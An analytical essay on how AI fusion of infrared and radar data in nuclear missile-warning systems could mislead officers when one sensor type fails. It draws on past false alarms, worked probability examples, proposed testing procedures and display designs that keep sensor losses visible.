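A third rating covers the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The instruction derives "warning coverage" from the infrared and radar ratings and defines it as the ability to detect long-range missile launches with dual phenomenology. So if the radars were down and every infrared satellite were working, the United States would still detect launches, but its warning coverage would be poor. A measure of whether at least one sensor was watching each area would not show this loss.

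The separate colours show which sensor type has a problem, but not how much of the threat area both types can observe. Suppose infrared and radar each cover 75 percent of the area, so both are green. If their gaps do not overlap, only 50 percent of the area has both types of coverage. The table gives the smallest and largest possible overlap for four combinations.

| Infrared and radar ratings | Smallest area observed by both | Largest area observed by both |
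|---|---|---|
| Green and green | 50% | 100% |
| Green and yellow | 0% | Just under 75% |
| Yellow and yellow | 0% | Just under 75% |
| Green and red | 0% | Just under 25% |

A system can also be rated green despite a serious local gap. If radars watch ten equal sectors and one sector's radar fails, sensor coverage falls from 100 to 90 percent and the rating stays green. But no radar could then confirm an infrared alarm about missiles arriving through that sector, and an attacker who knew about the gap would have good reason to use it.

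The colours measure the area covered, not whether the data are right. A radar with a frozen feed might keep counting towards a green rating until somebody noticed the fault. Still, the ratings give officers information that a single probability of attack leaves out.

### Reporting an outage

Theatre warning uses a different set of ratings. Each station that processes satellite data rates its sensors, processing equipment and communications for a given area, and its overall rating is the worst of the three. If the satellites and computers work but the communications link is down, the station's overall rating is that of the link. An average would make the station look partly usable when it could not send a warning.

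The requirement for a green sensor rating is also stricter than in strategic warning. Two infrared satellites must be able to view the whole area from different angles, which lets them locate a missile in three dimensions. With only one satellite, the system could still detect a launch, but the rating would no longer be green. For some areas, SBIRS calculates in real time the smallest missile it could detect, so operators can see when the system is still working but has become less sensitive.

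Station staff must immediately report a change in the station's rating to the Missile Warning Center if it lasts more than two minutes or they expect it to. The report describes the outage and gives its cause and expected recovery time. The center then tells the affected commanders the state of the whole theatre warning system. The station reports again when the outage ends.

The stated cause could help an officer judge what the outage means. A yes/no availability mask leaves out the cause, so it is the same for planned maintenance as for a missile strike.

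The instruction also covers failures of the equipment that carries warnings. In peacetime, the strategic system sends each message simultaneously over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. A computer deletes the second copy to avoid processing the same event twice. If the fast link fails, the data still arrive, but later.

If the data lines or main computers stop working, staff at the sensor sites read their reports aloud to the Missile Warning Center in a fixed format. A backup procedure, with its own rules for spoken reports, applies if both main centres for processing satellite data fail completely, but its details are blacked out. Accidents far from any sensor can also disrupt the system. Hayes cites the then head of Strategic Command as saying that two burst water pipes caused significant system outages at its headquarters in the winter of 2010–11.

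Theatre stations normally report launches by voice as well as by data message. Operators announce the launch on a conference call, say which country it came from, and then ask each command centre to confirm that it heard. If a centre does not answer, the operator says "Nothing Heard" and goes on to the next, so everyone on the call can tell that the centre is missing. Staff normally try to reach the missing centre by another line.

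## What would a fused verdict be worth in a nuclear crisis with one sensor type gone?

A fused verdict does not show that a sensor is missing unless its designers add a warning, whereas everyone on a conference call notices when a command centre fails to answer. With one sensor type gone, the verdict's worth depends on which type is missing, what the remaining one reports and how the model fills in the missing data. Experiments from other fields show which errors are possible, but no public test shows which of them a missile-warning model would make.

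### Who is working on such models?

The most direct public evidence comes from China. Richter and Tom cite three papers in which researchers linked to the Chinese military combine data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles. In one, a group from the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang wanted to make detection faster and more automatic. The other two, from 2017 and 2018, use a neural network to turn a missile's measured characteristics into one fused output. Asia Times describes another Chinese paper, on a nationwide missile-defence network whose data platform would fuse information from sensors, including some in space.

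China has both warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could practise dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom think it probably does not, partly because a fused verdict makes it harder to tell which sensor made a detection. They also see a strong Chinese preference for speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that their writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, a Chinese military university praised an official of the missile force's research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

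Chinese researchers study false alarms mostly as a technical problem. They have tried combining several radar scans before reporting a target, and have studied which natural sources of infrared light can cause false alarms in satellites. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones.

Three signs would count against their view: a fused verdict that only advises, a separate assessment for each sensor type, and more open discussion of false alarms among Chinese leaders. Richter and Tom find few of these signs in Chinese military journals, though they report some concern. In 2021, a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

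They also concede that outsiders cannot judge China's rules with high confidence, and that research on fusion does not prove that China lacks a dual-phenomenology requirement. Both caveats deserve a lot of weight. Armed forces have little reason to publish how they confirm an attack, so the absence of such a requirement from the journals is weak evidence that none exists. The papers show research interest, but not whether anyone has put such a model into service. Some of the work may also be meant for missile defence.

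Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that existing U.S. early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how the information is processed, verified and presented. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Firing at a false target wastes an interceptor, so a missile shield can act on a verdict that would be far too uncertain for a decision about nuclear retaliation. The risk is that the warning system later also uses verdicts from a model built for the shield.

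Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, quotes Russia's 2020 doctrine, which allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. In 2024 Russia extended the condition to cover a massive launch of other air and space weapons. The quoted wording applies to data produced by any method, and it leaves open whether data from one sensor type could count as reliable.

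The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not settle how those humans get their information. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that a "human in the loop" does not remove the dangers of AI in war. For nuclear warning, the best evidence on this comes from past alarms that people had to judge.

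### What separate sensor readings did in 1979, 1980 and 1983

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 began at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that analyses warning data. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software was running on NORAD's computers and its data somehow crossed into the live display; the familiar story that somebody loaded the wrong tape is a distortion. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure afterwards. An aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

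The White House papers in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) include defence secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed discrepancies, because they received some data straight from the sensors. The satellites, their data links and the radars were all working normally, and neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles. By Brown's account, officials dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

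For this reasoning to work, officers needed a separate path for the sensor data and had to know that the sensors were working, because an empty display from a dead radar would have proved nothing.

The same check worked in June 1980, but more slowly. NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message giving the number of attacking missiles, normally zero, and a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the alarm. The direct displays from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers.

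A learned fusion model would probably remove two of those clues. A wrong output such as 98.9 percent looks as plausible as a right one, and every command post would receive the same figure. Officers would have only the direct sensor data left, and some of that would be missing because one sensor type was gone.

The direct data also had a gap in 1980. The satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data to all four main command posts, but the radars for detecting intercontinental missiles sent data only to NORAD. NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending to the other command posts until it added a display after the alarms.

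On 3 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines even though the sensor displays were empty, and the episode lasted 33 minutes. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, sees no reasonable explanation for officers not ending it much earlier. He writes that they had the evidence but still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what they would have done if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. They could still have telephoned NORAD, as they did then, but the call might not have resolved anything if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its result.

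Strategic Air Command changed its procedure afterwards. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of attack, but was now told to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's analysis under most conditions.

The Soviet alarm of 1983 is weaker evidence for the value of a second sensor type. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it was too early for radar to detect any missiles. The useful check came from the same satellite that had caused the alarm. A computer had classified the satellite's signal as several launches and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Petrov's crew could also look at the satellite's picture, and Podvig's 2025 paper reports that they saw no launch in it.

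In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), Podvig adds that the system's designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment. He doubts that Petrov prevented a war, because three higher levels of command would have examined the alarm and the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. Still, the episode shows the value of unprocessed data, even from only one sensor type, as a check on the computer's assessment. A fused percentage shown without the underlying picture would have removed that check.

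### Two alarms with one sensor type dead

The officers of 1979 and 1980 would have had less data to compare if one sensor type had been missing. The earlier invented example shows how wrong a fused verdict could then be. The table gives the probability of attack when the radar has failed and the satellites raise an alarm, and when the satellites have failed and the radar shows a track.

| How the model treats the dead sensor | Radar dead, infrared alarm | Infrared dead, radar track |
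|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out (correct) | 49.5% | 8.7% |
| Reads zeros as "nothing detected" | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Invents a reading that matches the working sensor | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Keeps the average confidence it has with both sensors | 3% or 97% | 0.3% |

The correct figure is lower for a radar track because, in the example, radar has more false alarms than infrared. A radar track multiplies the odds of attack by 95, so starting odds of 1 to 1,000 become 0.095 to 1, or a probability of about 9 percent. If a crisis had already raised the starting odds to 1 to 100, the same track would raise the probability of attack to 49 percent.

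When the radar has failed and the satellites report launches, filling in the missing radar data with zeros could lead to a missed attack, because an officer who saw a fused verdict of 4.7 percent might wait for more evidence that could not come. Filling in an invented radar track could instead turn an infrared error into a false alarm, with a verdict of 98.9 percent.

False infrared alarms are common enough for this to matter. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, about eight a month, on detections of possible threats to North America. Modern equipment may produce fewer false alarms, and not all of those detections came from satellites. But if a radar were out for several weeks, a model that generated false radar confirmation could report more than once that an attack was nearly certain.

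Unchanged confidence is harder to classify because a tiny change in the assumptions can determine whether it risks a missed attack or a false alarm. Losing the radar should cut the model's average confidence after an infrared alarm from 97 to 50.5 percent, with "no attack" slightly more likely than "attack". A model that picked the likelier answer but kept its usual confidence would report a 3 percent probability of attack. If the odds of attack before the alarm were 1 to 900 instead of 1 to 1,000, "attack" would be slightly more likely, and the same model would report 97 percent.

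The invented reading does the most damage when the satellites are not working and the radar shows a track, because it raises the fused verdict from 8.7 percent to 98.9 percent. Radars have shown such tracks when there was no attack. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a spent rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile, and its report led to one of only four "threat assessment" conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. In such cases, a model that had learned that radar tracks usually follow infrared alarms might invent the missing alarm.

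The other two errors would hide a real attack, because a real track at 0.2 or 0.3 percent would look like routine noise. Russia is most exposed to this case, since it may have as few as one working infrared satellite.

Because the two kinds of evidence arrive up to 15 minutes apart, a mask that records only which sensors are working now can be wrong. It would mark a satellite that failed five minutes ago as missing, even though the satellite had already observed the launch area when the missile would have taken off and its data still count. It would also mark a satellite that came back into service five minutes ago as present, even though it missed the launch. The mask would have to record whether each satellite was working when the missile would have taken off.

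### One sensor type dead and the other quiet

A dead sensor is easiest to overlook when the other one reports nothing, because the screen looks the same as on any ordinary day.

If the radar is out and the infrared satellites detect nothing, there is no radar to catch an attack the satellites missed. In the example, the satellites miss 2 percent of attacks and radar misses 5 percent, so both miss only 0.1 percent. Losing the radar raises the share of undetected attacks from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. The displayed probability of attack is close to zero with or without the radar, and it stays close to zero under all three errors.

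Losing the satellites while the radar detects nothing is worse. While the satellites are working and detect no launches, the probability of attack is about 1 in 50,000. If they fail, it should return to the 1 in 1,000 that applied before any data arrived. The lack of radar detections cannot lower it again during the first 15 minutes of a possible attack.

A faulty model would stay at 1 in 50,000. It might treat zeros in the infrared input as "no launches", invent an infrared reading of "no launches" to match an empty radar picture, or leave its confidence unchanged and keep showing the figure from before the outage. All three errors would make it more likely that an attack is missed, or at least that half the warning time is lost.

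Even the correct figure would not help much here, because an officer would do nothing at 0.1 percent, just as at 0.002 percent. The officer needs to know that nobody could detect a launch at the moment. No probability of attack can express that, but the red, yellow and green ratings of SI 534-16 can.

### When the loss is itself evidence

A radar outage can be evidence of attack because attackers have reason to destroy radars, as the earlier examples showed. The calculation so far has left this out. If a radar is three times as likely to be dead during a nuclear attack as at other times, its loss triples the odds of attack after the infrared alarm and raises the probability from 49.5 to about 75 percent.

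Hart and Goldwater describe how an attack could produce this pattern. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive well before intercontinental ones and destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts. The radars would then stop working shortly before anyone needed them to confirm satellite detections of the intercontinental missiles.

A conventional war could produce the same outages. CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), a study based on eight crisis exercises with nearly 150 participants, warns that sensors serving both nuclear and conventional forces can become targets in a conventional conflict. Leaders may then be unable to tell whether they face a conventional or a nuclear threat. In one exercise, set in a crisis over Taiwan, an opponent dazzled American satellites and sent false navigation signals.

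Conventional attacks, like the drone strikes in the earlier example, make an outage weaker evidence of a nuclear attack. If radars become almost as likely to be out of action without a nuclear attack as with one, the likelihood ratio nears 1 and the probability of a nuclear attack returns to about 50 percent.

But the war changes the other figures too. If it raises the probability of a nuclear attack, before any alarm is considered, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the infrared alarm alone raises that probability to 91 percent. If conventional missile launches also make false infrared alarms ten times as common, it falls back to 49.5 percent. A model with fixed peacetime figures could greatly overestimate or underestimate the probability of an attack, and its sensor data might not reveal the error.

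Several outages at once are even harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on how the radars are connected. Suppose each of three radars is out 1 percent of the time normally and 3 percent of the time during an attack. If the outages are independent, losing all three multiplies the odds of an attack by 27 and raises its probability from 49.5 percent to 96 percent. Now suppose a single communications fault can cut off all three, with a probability of 0.1 percent whether or not an attack is under way. That fault is then by far the most likely cause in both situations, so losing all three multiplies the odds by only 1.03, and the probability of attack is 50 percent.

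Random modality dropout teaches a model none of this, because it removes the radar equally often from examples with and without an attack. The model learns to treat an outage as no evidence either way, which happens to be roughly right in a long conventional war but is wrong in a surprise attack. To teach a ratio of three, designers would have to remove the radar three times as often from examples with an attack as from those without. They would have to choose that ratio themselves, since nobody has measured the real one.

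Either choice also gives an opponent an opportunity. If the model counts outages as evidence of attack, anyone who can jam a radar can make an attack verdict more likely, including a third country that wants to provoke a crisis. If it doesn't, an attacker can disable a radar without making that verdict more likely.

### What fusion could save

The alternative, a strict rule that both sensor types must agree, is not safe either. It fails completely when one type is gone, as the same invented figures show.

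| Rule for reporting an attack | Attacks reported, both sensors working | False reports, both sensors working | Attacks reported, radar dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | 93.1% | 0.001% | 0% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.9% | 1.1% | 98% |

The strict rule prevents nearly all false reports, but an attacker can defeat it by destroying one sensor type. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, an article by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley for War on the Rocks, describes a related problem in the American system for detecting nuclear explosions, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". If the software requires several sensors to agree before it issues a report, it is less likely to report a real explosion.

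A good fusion model would not have to choose between these rules. After an infrared alarm with the radar out of service, it could report 49.5 percent, which is far more useful than reporting nothing. Richter and Tom grant that fusion can limit the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep a system working after a sensor fails and shorten its response time. The experiments in other fields support at least the claim that fusion can keep a system working. BEVFusion kept detecting objects when its lidar lost most of its field of view, while an older design did much worse.

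Warnings of real attacks have also been dismissed. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers in Hawaii detected more than 50 aircraft on radar, 137 miles away. One checked the equipment, found no fault and reported the detection. Headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within minutes. Nuño and Standley use the case to argue that officers who think a surprise attack very unlikely will look for harmless explanations. A fused verdict of 4.7 percent would give such officers a harmless explanation for signs of a real attack.

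How much harm a missed warning would do depends on how a country plans to use the warning. Podvig describes Soviet forces as designed to survive an attack and then retaliate. An alarm could at most lead to a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible, and the leadership would then wait for nuclear explosions. A country with such a plan can distrust a verdict that lacks one sensor type and still retaliate. Under the "early warning counterstrike" posture that Richter and Tom describe, China aims to launch before the first warheads explode. A false verdict of 98.9 percent might then go unchecked before a launch, and a false verdict of 4.7 percent could keep China from launching in time.

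A country can respond to a warning with steps short of a launch. Hart and Goldwater call the decision to send bomber crews to their aircraft in 1980 prudent, because it protected the bombers and did not commit anyone to an attack. Podvig accepts that the step was arguably reversible on 3 June, but finds it hard to justify repeating it on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors. A verdict of 49.5 percent from infrared alone would be ample reason for a step of that kind, but a very poor reason to launch a missile. A model that turned that verdict into 98.9 percent would hide the fact that the evidence supported only the precaution.

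## How could such a system be tested and made to show what it lacks?

Testers can find out before a crisis whether a model would turn 49.5 percent into 98.9 percent by removing a sensor's data and running the model again, as in the driving and medical experiments. They must also check whether the model's output shows that a sensor is missing.

A test of a model that combines infrared and radar could go as follows:

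1. Collect cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. Run the model on them with both sensors working.
2. Remove the radar data from every case and run the model again. Do the same with the infrared data, then with both.
3. Restore the data and degrade one sensor at a time. Add noise, hide part of the view, delay the feed, freeze it, and insert false data. Use at least two strengths of each fault, and include some faults that never occurred in training.
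4. Degrade both sensors together, as a nuclear explosion could.
5. Repeat the tests with an availability mask that wrongly marks the faulty sensor as working.
6. In each condition, record missed attacks, false alarms, calibration, and whether the output disclosed the loss.
7. Repeat everything with copies of the model trained from different random starting points.

If each sensor can be working, missing, or degraded in one of five ways at one of two strengths, it has 12 possible states, so two sensors have 144 combinations. A computer can test the model on the same cases under every combination.

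*MuteBench* shows how to make such comparisons fair. Zheng and colleagues chose the missing channels by a repeatable rule, so all six architectures lost the same data, and they trained each model three times. They also tested gaps within channels. Losing whole channels did more damage than these gaps on seven of the nine datasets, but the ranking of the architectures could change with the kind of loss, so testers need to try both. Training on the same losses used in the test would not suit missile warning, because a real radar may fail in a way that training never included.

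To pass the disclosure test, a system should quickly identify the affected sensor without reporting false outages. SI 534-16 requires theatre-warning staff to report outages longer than two minutes, which provides a benchmark for speed. Testers should create each fault at the sensor or in its data link and let the real monitoring equipment set the mask. Setting the mask by hand would not test whether that equipment can detect a frozen feed.

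Such a test could check a requirement already in the instruction. Hayes quotes it as "predictable and graceful performance degradation" for equipment that has to keep working throughout a nuclear war. A system whose verdict jumped from 4.7 to 98.9 percent because the radar had failed would not meet that requirement.

The test should also include officers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 specialists, notes that people often follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. Testers could show duty crews the same alarm with and without a notice that the radar is out and see whether the notice changes their decisions.

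### Does the model use the sensor at all?

Removing a sensor also helps show whether the model was using it. Asadi and colleagues, who found that vision-language models describe images they were never given, want removal tests to become standard. They argue that if a model's outputs barely change when an input is removed, the model was not basing its answers on that input. They would judge models by how much their performance changes without the input, as well as by accuracy.

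For a warning model, testers have to make this comparison case by case. In the earlier invented example, the two possible verdicts with a working radar are 98.9 and 4.7 percent. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average 49.5 percent, which is also the correct verdict when the radar is dead. A tester who compared only the averages would conclude that the model did not use its radar, although losing the radar should change individual verdicts by 47 percentage points on average.

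The table gives a model's verdict before and after testers remove the radar data. The direction of the change shows what kind of error the model makes.

| How the model treats the radar | Radar had shown a track | Radar had shown no track |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it, and leaves it out when it is dead (correct) | 98.9% → 49.5% | 4.7% → 49.5% |
| Uses it, but reads zeros as "no track" | 98.9% → 4.7% | 4.7% → 4.7% |
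| Uses it, but invents a track when it is dead | 98.9% → 98.9% | 4.7% → 98.9% |
| Never uses it | 49.5% → 49.5% | 49.5% → 49.5% |

Testers need cases where the radar shows tracks and cases where it shows none. If they used only cases with tracks, a model that invents tracks when radar data is missing would look as if it never used the radar. If they used only cases without tracks, a model that treats zeros as "no track" would also look as if it never used the radar.

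Asadi and colleagues' rule also has an exception, because a useful sensor may barely change the system's output on an ordinary day. In the example, the probability of attack is about 1 in a million when neither sensor detects anything. Losing the radar should raise it to 1 in 50,000, but a screen would show zero percent in both cases. Testers can detect the change by comparing the odds, which rise about 20-fold.

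The researchers also make tests harder by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. On three tests, only about a quarter of the questions remained, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them. For missile warning, the equivalent would be a set of cases that a model would misjudge from infrared data alone, such as sunlit clouds.

Such scores are useful only for comparing models. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy test fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the roughly 20 percent expected from random guessing. The method itself lowers the score, because it keeps only questions that the model has already answered wrongly once.

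### How much a clean record proves

If a model passes every trial, a rule written for surgeons can put an upper limit on its failure rate. When nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

The rule follows from the probability of n successes in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a model fails with probability p in each independent trial. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate at which the model would still pass all n trials 5 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

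Hart and Goldwater's count works out to 98 threat evaluations a year. The table shows how often a model could still fail at that rate, and how long it would take to collect the trials from real alarms.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures at that limit | Time to collect the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About one a year | 3 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About one a decade | 31 years |
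| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About one a century | 306 years |

These figures cover all alarms together. If the radar is out for 1 percent of them, collecting the same number of trials without radar takes 100 times as long. A single failure in 30,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

Running 300 recorded launches through 144 combinations of faults produces 43,200 results, but they still come from only 300 launches. Any unusual kind of launch missing from the recordings will also be missing from the results.

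Testers could take recordings of real launches, which are plentiful, remove the radar data, and see how the model responds. But none of these launches was a nuclear attack on the United States, so the test can reveal false alarms but not missed attacks.

The rate of missed attacks therefore has to be estimated by simulation, and all the trials from one simulator share its errors. If the simulator makes every exhaust plume slightly too bright, 30,000 successes show only that the model can detect plumes that are too bright. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator has such an error, and that the model would then miss half of all real attacks. That possibility adds 2.5 percentage points to the expected rate of missed attacks, which is 250 times the 1 in 10,000 rate that the trials seemed to establish. More runs of the same simulator would not reduce this added risk. A second simulator,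 built by another team from different measurements, might expose the error.

The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy would look for the faults that make the model fail most often.

### Published guidance

The United States seems to have published no guidance on how many trials would be enough, or on how a warning model should behave without one of its sensors. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. They considered AI riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult, conditions that all apply to missile warning.

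Later publications describe much the same gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) warns that governments may no longer be able to assume that they can test such technology adequately. It calls for regular, independent safety reviews that take AI into account. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) still urges states to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards, though classified rules may exist.

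The public American commitments are broader. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026; not the Hayes who analysed SI 534-16), a space-policy specialist's study of American nuclear command, cites a law stating that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It also quotes the head of Strategic Command, who promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions. An officer reading a fused verdict would satisfy that promise even if the verdict did not show that a radar had failed.

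Hays recommends independent audits, stress tests and exercises in which a team plays the attacker. He names commercial secrecy and excessive compartmentalization as obstacles.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that treats nuclear command as a testable system and quantifies the reliability of its procedures. Testers could extend that practice to warning models, but they could not rehearse a real attack many times, as crews can with a procedure.

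### Designs that keep the loss visible

One design shows each sensor's result beside the fused one. With the radar down, a screen could show "infrared 49.5 percent, radar no data, fused 49.5 percent". This would help operators trace data to its source, which Richter and Tom consider a precondition for dual phenomenology. Moayedikia's system provides similar information through vacuity scores that identify the absent or uninformative modality causing the uncertainty.

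The separate verdicts are independent only if each comes from its own model, which never receives the other sensor's data. Developers then have to build and test three models instead of one, and officers have to interpret three numbers in a few minutes. The numbers also do not combine in an obvious way. In the example, an infrared alarm alone gives 49.5 percent and a radar track alone gives 8.7 percent, but together they give 98.9 percent. An officer who expected the fused figure to lie between the other two might distrust a correct verdict.

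A variation on this needs only one model. Asadi and colleagues suggest running it with and without an input and comparing the results before giving an answer. They report that a similar check in a system for heart scans cut its rate of mirages to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy. A warning screen could show "98.9 percent with radar, 49.5 percent without", so that an officer could see how much the result depended on the radar. This takes more computing than a single run, and it works only if the model handles a missing radar correctly, because a model that invents a track would show 98.9 percent both times.

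Another safeguard is to let independent equipment set the availability mask, so the model does not have to infer it from the data. A basic monitor would check each radar's power supply and the time stamps on its messages. According to Hayes, the American warning radars also track satellites. A stronger monitor could therefore work out which known satellites should pass through a radar's view and check whether the radar reports them on time. A frozen or delayed feed would fail this check even if each message looked normal, and so would an empty list from a dead radar. An attacker who knew the orbits could still forge the expected tracks.

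The monitor adds a point of failure. If it wrongly marks a working radar as dead, the model discards good evidence, and a verdict that should be 4.7 or 98.9 percent becomes 49.5 percent. An opponent who broke into the monitor could make the model ignore a working radar without tampering with the radar itself. Hays classes AI for routine monitoring of warning sensors as low risk, which seems too low for a monitor that sets the mask, because a missed outage could hide an attack.

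Designers can also program the display never to call an alarm "confirmed" when only one sensor type supports it. The label would depend on which sensors had detected the attack, whatever the probability. If the radar were down, an infrared alarm with a 99 percent probability would stay unconfirmed, even if an imputation network had filled in a matching radar track.

However, officers would see "unconfirmed" very often, including for about the first 15 minutes of a real intercontinental attack. They might learn to ignore the label unless it also included the reason, such as "missiles below radar horizon" or "radar out of service since 14:02".

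People may also relax such a rule under pressure. In peacetime, theatre-warning operators must take two separate actions to send a missile report, which prevents accidental releases. SI 534-16 allows a site commander to require only one in a crisis or war. A label built into the software would be harder to waive, but also harder to correct if the software wrongly counted a working radar as dead.

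### Confirmation with one sensor type gone

Even with a clear display, a government has to decide in advance what counts as confirmation when one sensor type is missing. It can withhold confirmation, accept a single sensor type, or turn to another source.

Accepting warnings from one sensor type allows warning to continue but makes false alarms far more common. In the example, infrared alone gives a false alarm 100 times as often as both sensors together, and radar alone 1,000 times as often. Hays cautions that faster, automated warning may bypass the sensors needed to check a first report. He compares the danger to 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

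If the radars are gone, a second infrared satellite could provide a partial check. Sunlight that a cloud reflects into one satellite's detector will often miss another satellite at a different angle. Suppose the second satellite raises an alarm in 98 percent of attacks and in 20 percent of the first satellite's false alarms. A second alarm would then raise the probability of attack from 49.5 to 83 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for a radar track. The two satellites could share a fault in their software or ground station, so alarms from both would not count as dual phenomenology.

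American space-based sensors that detect nuclear explosions provide a physically different kind of evidence and can show that an attack is nuclear, which neither infrared nor radar can do. But they cannot detect a missile in flight, so they confirm an attack only after a warhead has exploded, perhaps 30 minutes after an intercontinental launch. One explosion also reveals little about how many more warheads are coming. SI 534-16 requires a new assessment of every explosion, regardless of earlier assessments.

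Withholding confirmation when a sensor type is missing avoids the extra false alarms, but it lets an enemy block confirmation by destroying one sensor type. Automatically accepting the remaining sensor type alone would prevent this, but an enemy could then make false confirmations 100 times as likely by destroying the radars.

The best reply to the blocking objection is that a country whose forces can survive an attack does not need immediate confirmation. Hays argues that stability depends less on speed than on assured control and restraint, and that redundancy and resilience make the ability to strike back credible. If enough weapons would survive and leaders could still send orders to them, blocking confirmation would delay retaliation but not prevent it. Meanwhile, the country could take precautions short of a launch.

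This reply is weaker for a country that expects to lose most of its weapons or its leaders in the first strike. It would have more reason to accept a single sensor type, which would raise its risk of launching on a false alarm. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop pointed out that governments have other ways than AI to gain decision time, some of them possibly less risky. For such a country, weapons and command posts that are harder to destroy would probably buy more time than a better fusion model.
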